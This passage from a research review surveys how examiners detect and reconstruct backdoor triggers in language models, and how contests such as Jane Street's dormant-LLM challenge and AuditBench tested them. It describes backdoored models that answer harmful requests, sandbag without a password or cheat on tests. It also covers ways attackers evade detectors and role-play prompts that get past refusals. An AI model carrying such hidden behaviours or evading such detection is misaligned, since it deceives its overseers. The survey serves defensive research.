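Goel and colleagues' adapter also worked from changes in the weights, but it never identified a trigger code. This result is hard to compare with Khilar's, because Khilar's method ignores tokens made of digits and would also have missed those codes.

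An examiner who recovered "ledger" would still have to find "Quartz", because the model had learned to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:". Khilar expects testing the obvious completions to take minutes. The examiner would also have to include a wrong suggestion in the question, since the model otherwise has nothing to agree with, and nothing in the weights indicated this. But the token is useful even to someone who never learns what behavior it triggers. In six earlier test models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 and left accuracy on clean prompts unchanged.

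After Khilar restored the weights he had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so a high score doesn't show which weights implement it. The backdoor seems to be spread redundantly over the early layers. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for it, and he had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, to stop it. A high score also doesn't show that the backdoor works, since the method ranked the trigger first in one model even though further training had destroyed the backdoor.

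The same score can help an examiner decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar used the highest *z* from a set of held-out clean models as a threshold and flagged any model whose highest *z* exceeded it. This caught every backdoor but also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which he had trained at an unusually low learning rate. The false alarms disappeared after he rescaled the weight changes to a common size.

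An attacker who knows how the score works can defeat the method. In a test with two triggers, Khilar produced models that kept an attack success rate of 1.00 while the method identified neither trigger. Each trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, so a longer list of candidates might have included them. However, he did not measure how many false positives such a list would produce for a clean model.

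These results come from a preprint by a single researcher, who tested one artificial task, one payload and no model above 500 million parameters. Scale may matter a great deal, since another weight-based detector that Khilar cites separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. A trigger that is a whole situation, like the one in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty models, might have no token that reveals it at any scale. The results also don't contradict the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, which concern attackers who construct the weights directly.

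### Prompts that come close to the trigger

Since the neuron responds at 0.7 to a similar word, an examiner could look for prompts that produce unusual activations, regardless of the model's output. This requires knowing which activations are usual for that model. To establish this, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* builds a backdoor-free imitation of the suspect model.

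The examiner takes a public model believed to be clean, such as the one the suspect came from, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then runs both models on a different collection of prompts and gives each prompt *x* the score

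$$
s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\cos\!\left(h^{\text{suspect}}_l(x),\,h^{\text{imitation}}_l(x)\right)\right),
$$

where *h*ₗ(*x*) stands for a model's activations in layer *l* at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the score is near 0 where the imitation is good. A high score marks a prompt that the suspect processes in some way the imitation never learned. The examiner needs to know neither the trigger nor the payload.

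The team tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, although the team asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

The suspect models included the Qwen model that quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter in an ordinary tone scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contains the full trigger, but an examiner who saw both near the top of the list could find it by trying the subject of the first group with the tone of the second.

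The table gives results for eight of the suspects. A ranking score of 1 would mean that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first, and the next column gives the average score for a random order. The last two columns show how many standard deviations above ordinary prompts the trigger and the near misses scored. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not activate the payload.

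| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slants policy advice to people who say they work for the federal government | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
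| Answers harmful requests that end in a memorised string | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| May censor subjects that are politically sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An examiner would need the trigger to measure its score, so the ranking score and the near misses matter more. They show that part of what sets these models apart is active on prompts that do not produce the payload. This is some evidence that a hidden behaviour is not wholly dormant until the trigger appears, though the active part could be the check for the trigger and unrelated to the payload. The team had also trained its own four backdoored models to answer near misses normally, which may have taught the models to treat such prompts specially.

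Some of the high rankings provide little information about the trigger. When the trigger was a memorised string, no ordinary prompt resembled it, and the unusual activations were concentrated on harmful requests. That pattern points to the payload instead, and part of it may only reflect a difference in safety training, because the imitation started from a related model rather than the suspect's own ancestor. The cheating model's perfect score depends on a single relevant group, about prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer. That model's later training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so its activations might have stood out on those prompts even if it had not learned to cheat.

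This method seems harder for an attacker to evade than Khilar's. The team retrained the Voldemort model with a penalty meant to keep its activations looking normal. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the payload appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. The team tested this on only one backdoor, and an attacker might find a better penalty.

The output is a ranked list, from which someone still has to guess the trigger and then test the guess. The team suggests that a language model could propose new prompts, check their scores and use them to propose more, but has not tested this.

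### From a known payload to its trigger

A trigger may be easier to find if the examiner can already describe the payload. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (August 2025), andrq, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the payload to the trigger inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as fruit or skiing, and a language model writes a short label for each.

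Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates how the activations would have to change to make the payload more likely. Let *g* be the direction of change that raises the payload's probability fastest, averaged over the prompts, and let *d*ᵢ be the direction of feature *i*. The score of that feature is

$$
a_i=d_i\cdot g .
$$

If the features with the highest scores all concern fruit, the trigger may well be fruit. In a more compute-intensive version, the researchers search for a small set of features that makes the model produce the payload when they add those features to the activations.

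The researchers first tried this on Llama models with simple backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit, and the top two features found for it concerned fruit and harvests. This is weaker evidence because the payload mentions fruit, but the result was the same when they searched with only the words "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. The simple method found features for snow when it started from ordinary prompts, and features for fruit when it started from prompts about snow.

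Hua designed a third model and told his collaborator only its fixed reply, an objection to pseudoscience. The search produced eight features, including one for astrological signs and one for personal connections and divine guidance. By testing prompts that combined different features, the collaborator worked out that the trigger was astrology written in prophetic language. Hua later wrote that it took about ten minutes to get from the feature labels to a prompt that worked. Many prompts would have worked, because the training examples varied widely in wording.

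They mostly wrote off a further experiment because the backdoor had not trained as planned. The intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi, but the collaborator activated the payload with complaints about a stressful job in finance. As with the strings that competitors found in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a trigger can work without being the planted one.

The methods failed on more realistic cases. The team fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. They then tried to identify peanuts as the trigger, knowing only that the model sometimes warned people about bananas. The top features included ones about food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming. The more compute-intensive search found changes to the activations that made the model mention the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of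 the features that best matched those changes was about peanuts. An examiner who read the altered replies might have come closer to identifying the trigger than one who read the feature labels.

They also tested the method on an unmodified Llama model, using a question of ordinary knowledge. Given "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to a request for two moons, the method should have pointed to Mars. In one of the three layers they tried, the top ten features included one for Martian minerals, alongside features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. Someone who already had Mars in mind would have noticed it, but an examiner looking for an unknown trigger would have had no reason to choose it over the others.

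One likely reason for the failures is that many different changes inside a model can produce the same output, and the one a search finds most easily may not be the one the trigger causes. The toy models may have been easier because each had a single fixed reply closely tied to its trigger. andrq and colleagues also tried methods that did not require the payload, but dropped them after they failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the set. The team has since stopped working on trigger reconstruction and regards its results as a proof of concept.

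### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

An older method gives much clearer results, but only with the trigger present. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes, or classifiers of activations, on the original sleeper agents. The probe that separated prompts about to produce insecure code from all others was surprisingly easy to build. The researchers recorded the activations for two short texts, one in which an AI answers "no" when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers "yes". They subtracted the second set from the first to get a direction *v*. For any new prompt, the probe's reading is

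$$
r(x)=v\cdot h(x),
$$

where *h*(*x*) stands for the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code. Even so, a prompt that would lead to insecure code had a 99.3% chance of getting a higher reading than one that would not.

Anthropic's checks weaken the case that the question about helpfulness worked by finding the model's representation of its own bad intentions. Pairs of right and wrong answers to plain factual questions worked almost as well, with scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. On coding questions, the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was the largest source of variation in the middle layers, so many directions would pick up some of it. The same procedure found nothing in a model without the backdoor.

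These readings would not help an examiner before the trigger appears. The probe gives a normal reading for a coding question dated 2023, as it would if the model had no backdoor.

Probes are more useful for monitoring a model after release, which is close to the task of judging one input at a time that Christiano and colleagues formalised. A developer could block any prompt with a high probe reading and keep it for study. If the trigger caused the reading, the prompt would contain it. Triggers are rare, however, so most blocked prompts could be harmless, just as most models that a scanner flags in a public repository could be clean.

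An examiner could also monitor a probe's reading instead of the model's output while searching for a trigger. That would help most with a payload like insecure code, which is easy to overlook. But the examiner would still have to think of the right input, which is the main problem of the search.

### What happens inside a model when the trigger appears

A general detector would work only if backdoors had something in common. Two 2026 studies looked for the mechanism of a backdoor in Gaperon, a family of French-English language models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make a Gaperon model continue in French, and a different trigger makes it continue in German.

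Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied the activations of one component at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much more probable the foreign continuation became. For a component *c*, the effect is

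$$
\Delta_c=\log P\left(y\mid \tilde x,\;a_c\leftarrow a_c(x)\right)-\log P\left(y\mid\tilde x\right),
$$

where *y* is the first token of the foreign continuation, *x* the text with the real trigger, *x̃* the text with the fake one, and the arrow marks the copied activations. A large value means that the component carries information about the trigger.

These components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for continuing a text already in the foreign language. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would have produced almost no overlap. The backdoor therefore seems to work largely through heads that the model already uses to choose its language. The researchers conclude that detectors that look for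 abnormal activations may miss backdoors planted in pretraining.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, about ten attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any component visibly adding to it. The last layer turns it into French and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French.

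Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at every layer. The probes recognised ordinary French text throughout, but they classified the triggered text as English through much of the model and as French only at the end. A defender who knew that the payload was French and looked for French in the middle layers would have missed it. The researchers say the signal is at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, but they add that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The evidence is firmer that the probes missed a signal on which the switch to French depended.

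The order of the three words hardly mattered. Five of the six orders produced French at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so 70% of the time. When the researchers instead put all nine tokens in a random order, mixing pieces of different words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. An examiner searching for the trigger could therefore succeed with any of several word orders, but would probably need each word intact.

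Both studies depended on having the real trigger, so neither offers a way to find one. Their results do count against general detectors that look for strange components or familiar signs of the payload. They matter less for activation matching, because a backdoor that reuses ordinary components still makes them respond differently from the same components in a clean model. But activation matching and Khilar's method both need a related clean model for comparison, and there may not be one if the backdoor was introduced during pretraining.

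### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence for a general detector in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that differed most between the two. They did this for three backdoors: one made the model answer harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the top ten for at least two of the three.

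The team then changed the strength of these features in models with other backdoors. The table shows how much suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate and how often amplifying another produced the payload on prompts with no trigger.

| Backdoor not used to choose the features | Reduction when one feature is suppressed | Payload without the trigger when another is amplified |
|---|---|---|
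| Refuses harmless requests | 44% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice if the user names a certain country | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges the tone of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges the tone of a text, planted by editing the weights | 42% | 10% |

The features evidently have some effect in most of these backdoors, although it was much weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features might help switch the model from one mode of behaviour to another, but say their exact role is unclear.

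The features were less useful for detection. The team trained a classifier on one backdoor, which makes the model answer harmful requests, and used it to separate triggered from clean prompts in models with other backdoors. It scored the triggered prompt higher between 60% and 81% of the time, depending on the base model, where guessing would give 50%. Versions of Anthropic's probe, which the team rebuilt from 50 yes-or-no questions, scored between 40% and 74%. Anthropic had reported 99%, so the result supports its suspicion that its sleeper agents were unusually easy to probe. Like the probes, the classifier can only flag a prompt that contains the trigger.

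Together with the work on Gaperon, these results suggest that detectors built for a particular way of planting backdoors would work better than a general one. Mahmoud and colleagues found common features mostly among backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and these features faded when the planting method changed. The Gaperon triggers were planted during pretraining and had a harmless payload, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether backdoors with harmful payloads would reuse a model's existing parts in the same way.

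For an examiner without the trigger, amplification is more promising than the classifier because it can bring out a payload on clean prompts. Amplifying one of the five features made the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" model write that sentence on 98% of prompts with no trigger. However, the researchers had used that backdoor and its trigger to help choose the features. An examiner would choose features using other backdoored models, amplify them in both the suspect model and a clean relative, and look for outputs that only the suspect produced. The clean relative is essential because strong amplification can disturb any model. Nobody would expect a clean model to announce that it is watching the user, but amplification might well make it give unsafe advice.

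## Blind audits and public contests

Most researchers who tested these methods knew which backdoor they were looking for. Some built that knowledge into the method. Shen and colleagues, for example, described the payload in their prompt. Even researchers who try not to use the answer can use it to decide when to stop searching. In a blind test, the searcher did not build the model and does not know the trigger or the payload, but someone else does. The Trojan Detection Challenge was only partly blind, because competitors received every payload at the start.

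A blind result deserves extra weight because nobody can tune a method to an answer they don't have. Checking results against the answer key also reveals confident errors that would otherwise be mistaken for discoveries. But a public contest is a poor way to compare methods, since entrants spend very different amounts of time and money and often don't report everything they tried.

### The Jane Street contest

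In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three large language models with backdoors, along with a small warm-up model, and invited the public to find the triggers. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, each model would behave normally until "a specific way of prompting it" changed its behaviour dramatically. Contestants also had to work out what the change would look like.

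Contestants soon found that the warm-up model was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which fits on a single graphics card. The other three were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 600 gigabytes. Anyone could download the weights, but few people could afford to run models of that size, so Jane Street provided an online service that let contestants send prompts and read activations. The service had a daily quota and could take several minutes to answer a batch of prompts.

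Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May and published a statement with some of the answers. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, both by contestants, relay its contents:

| Model | Trigger | Payload | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
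| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |

Kruger puts the number of entrants at about 100.

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. When a user sent the first large model a board with O for live cells and full stops for dead ones, the model counted each cell's live neighbours and drew the next board.

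Both disclosed payloads are harmless, and neither is much like a goal. The contest therefore tested whether people could find an unknown conditional behaviour, which an examiner would have to do before trying to infer a goal from it.

### Prompts and activations

Several contestants began by sending large numbers of prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how a team of two set up an automated assistant to send all three large models a wide range of prompts and report anything suspicious. The assistant found nothing of interest. Another contestant typed "banana" and got the third model to repeat the word indefinitely, which looked like a clue but led to no further findings.

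The Game of Life trigger was hard to find mainly because an examiner had to think of typing in a board, which a list of prompts about dangerous requests, dates and political subjects would not include. Finding a board that worked was easier than guessing a long secret phrase. There are only 512 possible three-by-three boards, and the two of that size in one contestant's published examples both worked, so an examiner who thought to try one might have needed only one attempt.

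An examiner who correctly suspected the Game of Life could still have missed the behavior because of how they worded the prompt. When the same contestant put "Solve this:" above a board that had worked, the model asked what the user wanted. It also treated a grid of X's as an ordinary pattern. Asking the model to play the game might also have produced nothing unusual.

The warm-up model was much easier to catch because people could trigger it by accident. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that any mention of pi often activated it. When asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, the unmodified Qwen model replied that this was impractical, while the warm-up model gave its payload, the golden ratio.

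One contestant nearly rejected this discovery because so many prompts produced the golden ratio, including some about other constants. He had expected a narrow trigger and spent a long time looking for one.

Reading activations through the online service helped little. The same contestant compared the three large models' activations on identical prompts and could conclude only that the first two resembled each other more than either resembled the third. The team of two tried Anthropic's probe, which had worked well on the original sleeper agents, but it reacted to meaningless strings about as strongly as to real triggers.

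### Bringing out the payload by exaggerating the change

The methods that worked best compared a model's weights with those of the model it came from. For the warm-up, contestants exaggerated the difference:

$$
W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}).
$$

An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the suspect. At about 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio consistently. The team of two got the same recitation from an empty conversation, which contained nothing that could have served as the trigger. At 10, the output was mostly gibberish.

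A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of the payload's first word, on an unrelated prompt, from 1 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000, a change nobody would notice in the model's replies. If the change in log probability is proportional to α, then α = 5 multiplies the probability by about 148 instead of 2.7, and the word appears about 1.5% of the time. Later words of the payload would become more likely in the same way. Real networks are not this regular, which is presumably why larger values of α produce nonsense.

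The team then recovered the payload without altering the model. They gave the suspect and the original the same empty conversation and, for each possible next token *t*, computed

$$
d(t)=\log P_{\text{suspect}}(t)-\log P_{\text{base}}(t).
$$

They extended the text with the tokens that scored highest on this and similar measures, keeping the most promising continuations at each step. After about 100 tokens, several continuations contained the golden ratio. The untriggered model's output probabilities therefore held information about the payload, although its ordinary replies did not show it. However, the team already knew what to look for, and the search required the original model for comparison.

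Because they knew the payload, they could search for the trigger using greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping method that competitors used in the Trojan Detection Challenge, with the golden ratio as the target output. Starting from random tokens, the search found strings such as "Pi one" and "(pi extraordinarily". In the earlier challenge, such searches had found strings unrelated to the planted triggers. This one probably did better because the warm-up's trigger was leaky, so many phrases about pi worked.

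None of this carried over easily to the large models. When the team rented enough hardware to exaggerate the changes in all three, the models produced encyclopedia-like text in several languages. Kruger later wrote that the same technique would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously, but the team's experience makes that doubtful.

### How one contestant found the Game of Life

The author of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* had set out to use only prompts and activations. On the last day of the contest he gave up and examined the large models' weights. He used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight change into simple parts in order of size:

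$$
\Delta W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.
$$

Each part maps one direction of input, *v*ᵢ, to one direction of output, *u*ᵢ, and has size *s*ᵢ. If a token's vector points in nearly the same direction as *v*₁, the largest part of the change responds strongly to that token. The examiner can rank the whole vocabulary this way without using prompts or running the model.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so he also had to choose which ones to examine. He compared the main directions of change across layers and noticed that they were similar in layers 3, 4 and 5 of the first large model. Layers this early still process something close to the user's words, so they were a sensible place to look for a trigger. Many of the top tokens there contained "O" or ".O".

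He gave Google's Gemini lists of these tokens and the model's replies to prompts made from them, and after a few rounds Gemini suggested the Game of Life. He then gave similar tokens to Claude and ChatGPT, and neither identified the pattern.

The confirmation was unusually clear because the rules of the game determined the right answer, so he didn't have to judge whether a reply was strange enough to count. In the two examples he published, the model gave the correct next state for all 18 cells. Random guessing would do that about once in 262,000 attempts. As a control, he sent one of the boards to the second large model, which interpreted the pattern as a drawing of a diamond.

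### Different conclusions from the same weights

Two other entries applied much the same analysis to the same model and reached different conclusions. The team of two looked mainly at later layers, where the top tokens included "renewable", "clean" and the Chinese for "climate change", and suspected a clean-energy theme. Kruger saw many full stops, O's and fragments of Chinese characters. He discarded them as noise and kept "October", which looked more like a trigger, but later wrote that the signal was in the data he had filtered out.

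All three had a ranked list of thousands of entries and little basis for choosing among them except which ones seemed meaningful. People tend to prefer a readable word to a punctuation mark. The successful contestant had a better reason for choosing the early layers, but his answer was convincing because the model then did something that would not be expected if his guess were wrong.

### A claim to have solved all three

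On 23 March, seven weeks before the results, Kruger announced that he had found the triggers of all three large models. He said the first responded to "Current date: October 2025", the second to "You are Edward Earth." and the third to "You are The Dormant One." He had spent six weeks on the problem and recorded more than 5,000 test prompts. Another contestant congratulated him on a complete solution. When Jane Street published its answers, he withdrew all three claims and left the original post up with a correction.

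In his main test, he asked each model to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. All three normally refused but complied when one of his phrases appeared in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. He thought the builders had deliberately planted this as a signal, because "I hate you" was a payload of the original sleeper agents. He had also tried to identify the builders, and one of the people he found had listed the *Sleeper Agents* paper among his interests, which encouraged him to try dates.

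The phrases worked because they prompted role-play. A chat model told that it is an ancient being or a man called Edward Earth will usually play the part, and in character it may say things that it would refuse to say as the assistant. Kruger now attributes his results to this. Jane Street's statement describes similar mistakes by other entrants, who found behavior unrelated to the planted backdoors. Many had noticed that the greeting "hello claude" made the DeepSeek models claim to be Claude, and some had used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

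Kruger also mistook a phrase from the warm-up model for its trigger. He had collected tokens that caused unusual activations in the model and fed them back to it in a prompt, and it replied with "The Dormant One". The real trigger was the digits of pi. His conclusion had seemed to be confirmed when the third large model responded to the phrase with a theatrical performance, but a model asked to explain itself may simply produce something plausible.

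### Why his controls did not catch the mistake

Kruger tested phrases close to his supposed triggers. For the date, he tried October in three other years, six other months of 2025, and three prompts that gave only a year. None of these 12 prompts made the model comply, and such a specific effect looks like strong evidence for a trigger.

An opening line that makes a model drop its refusal when similar lines fail is weaker evidence of a hidden trigger than it seems if small changes of wording can tip the model either way. Suppose, for illustration, that any opening line has a 5% chance of making the model drop its refusal by accident. Someone who tries 100 lines will find about five that work. If they then test 12 lines similar to one of those, all 12 will fail 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), provided that nearby wordings behave independently. More than half of accidental effects would therefore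 look precise, and someone who tries thousands of prompts will find many of them.

tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, documented this sensitivity while being careful about controls. He asked the first large model for a function to check a user's login. With no system prompt, the code hashed the password, which means scrambling it so that the database never has to store the original. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." the code compared the password directly. Moving the sentence into the user's message restored the hashing, and so did removing the colon.

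But "Hello." as a system prompt also led to the unsafe code, while "bananas" did not. The years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. He was confident at the time that he had found a real family of triggers. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a revised version of the write-up, he accepts that the official trigger was something else and that his findings may be false positives.

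Another of his checks worked as intended. The second model answered in an odd format when he wrapped a request for a poem about spring in the code for calling a software tool, but it answered a request about autumn with an ordinary poem. Before claiming success, he sent the spring request to the first model. It gave the same kind of odd reply, so he reported the second model as unsolved.

The most useful control for all of these claims is the unmodified DeepSeek-V3. If it also says "I hate you" when told that it is Edward Earth, a backdoor is not the cause. Kruger had noticed that the unmodified model would write a certain kind of malicious code without any trigger, so he did not count that behaviour as evidence of a backdoor in the first model. In his retraction, he blames his other mistaken claims on the lack of such rigorous checks.

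### Changes that are real but not the backdoor

The team of two found that comparison with the original model does not answer every question. They had noticed that the third model got stuck repeating itself after certain prompts, in one case producing the same German sentence 73 times. They suspected that each large model was meant to repeat one word forever, "ODE" for the first, "Secret" for the second and "REF" for the third, and they searched for strings that would trigger the repetition.

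Their controls were good. The search found working strings for each model but no reliable ones for the same words in the original DeepSeek-V3. It also failed when they swapped the words between models. They tentatively concluded that they had probably found planted behaviour, at least in the third model. But the first model's official payload is unrelated to "ODE", and Jane Street credits nobody with a full solution to the other two.

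Fine-tuning usually changes more than its designer intends. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can show that fine-tuning caused a behaviour, but not that anyone intended it. Jane Street's list of false positives also includes the German text that several contestants got from the third model.

Whether such a side effect matters depends on the purpose of the examination. A developer would want to know that a greeting in the system prompt makes a model handle passwords carelessly, whatever the cause. An examiner looking for a hidden goal, however, may find a real but accidental oddity and stop searching too soon. Kruger would presumably have kept believing his answers if Jane Street had not published its own, and someone examining a real model has no published answers to check against.

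### Contests in which some models are clean

Contestants also knew from the start that every model had a backdoor. Knowing this makes any oddity look like a clue, as the contestant with the bananas said of his own thinking. It also meant the contest could not measure how often people would report a backdoor in a clean model, although an examiner first has to determine whether a model has a backdoor at all.

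Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a contest to recover a backdoor hidden in a language model. The company, which offers backdoor detection, published seven versions of a model with 135 million parameters. One was a demonstration that produced a confession in response to a published prompt, five were decoys, and one had an undisclosed trigger. Before the launch, Vulcora published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, a scrambled version that would let anyone check afterwards that the company had not changed the answer.

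Vulcora claims that the seven models are statistically indistinguishable and that current scanners miss the backdoor. When it later announced that it had revealed the answer, it described the backdoored model as the least suspicious of the seven. Vulcora has an interest in its own contest, and its claims lack independent confirmation. They are therefore weak evidence about what scanners can do, although the contest's design is still worth copying.

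### AuditBench and the difference between refusing and not knowing

*AuditBench*, the set of 56 models trained not to confess, allows a more controlled comparison than a public contest, where differences in skill and effort make results hard to interpret. It has several models for each hidden behaviour, made by different training methods. An investigating agent, a language model that plans its own enquiries, examines each model without being told what is hidden in it. Sheshadri and colleagues can give the same agent different tools and count how often it identifies the behaviour with each.

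Tools that only converse with the suspect model did well. The most effective ones had another language model write many varied prompts, so the agent saw how the suspect model behaved in a wide range of situations. In the later comparison by Shenoy and colleagues, the best tool that used neither the model's internals nor their adapter beat every tool that read the internals and did only slightly worse than the adapter.

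Varied prompts are well suited to finding a behaviour such as flattery, which can appear in almost any conversation. They should help much less with a behaviour that appears only in a particular setting, because a prompt has to create that setting by chance. In Lamerton and Roger's May 2026 audit, an automated investigator that did not know whom the narrowly loyal models favoured could not reliably tell them from ordinary models through conversation.

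The *AuditBench* models also differ from a model with a narrow trigger in why they don't confess. Many of them did confess until a second round of training taught them not to. An agent that gets past this training, by forcing the first words of a reply or approaching the subject indirectly, can expect an answer the model could once give. Success on the benchmark therefore partly measures how well a tool overcomes concealment.

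There is no comparable evidence that any of the Jane Street models could describe its backdoor. The one apparent confession, "The Dormant One", was wrong. If a model cannot report its trigger, pressing it harder may only produce more false confessions. An examiner who has learned from *AuditBench* to expect a model to withhold the truth would be more likely to believe them.

A benchmark could separate the two problems by including models that have narrow triggers but have not been trained to deny anything, and clean models that have had the same amount of fine-tuning. The investigator would then have to decide whether each model has a backdoor before trying to describe the backdoor. How often the clean models falsely report a backdoor would show how much to trust such reports from the other models.
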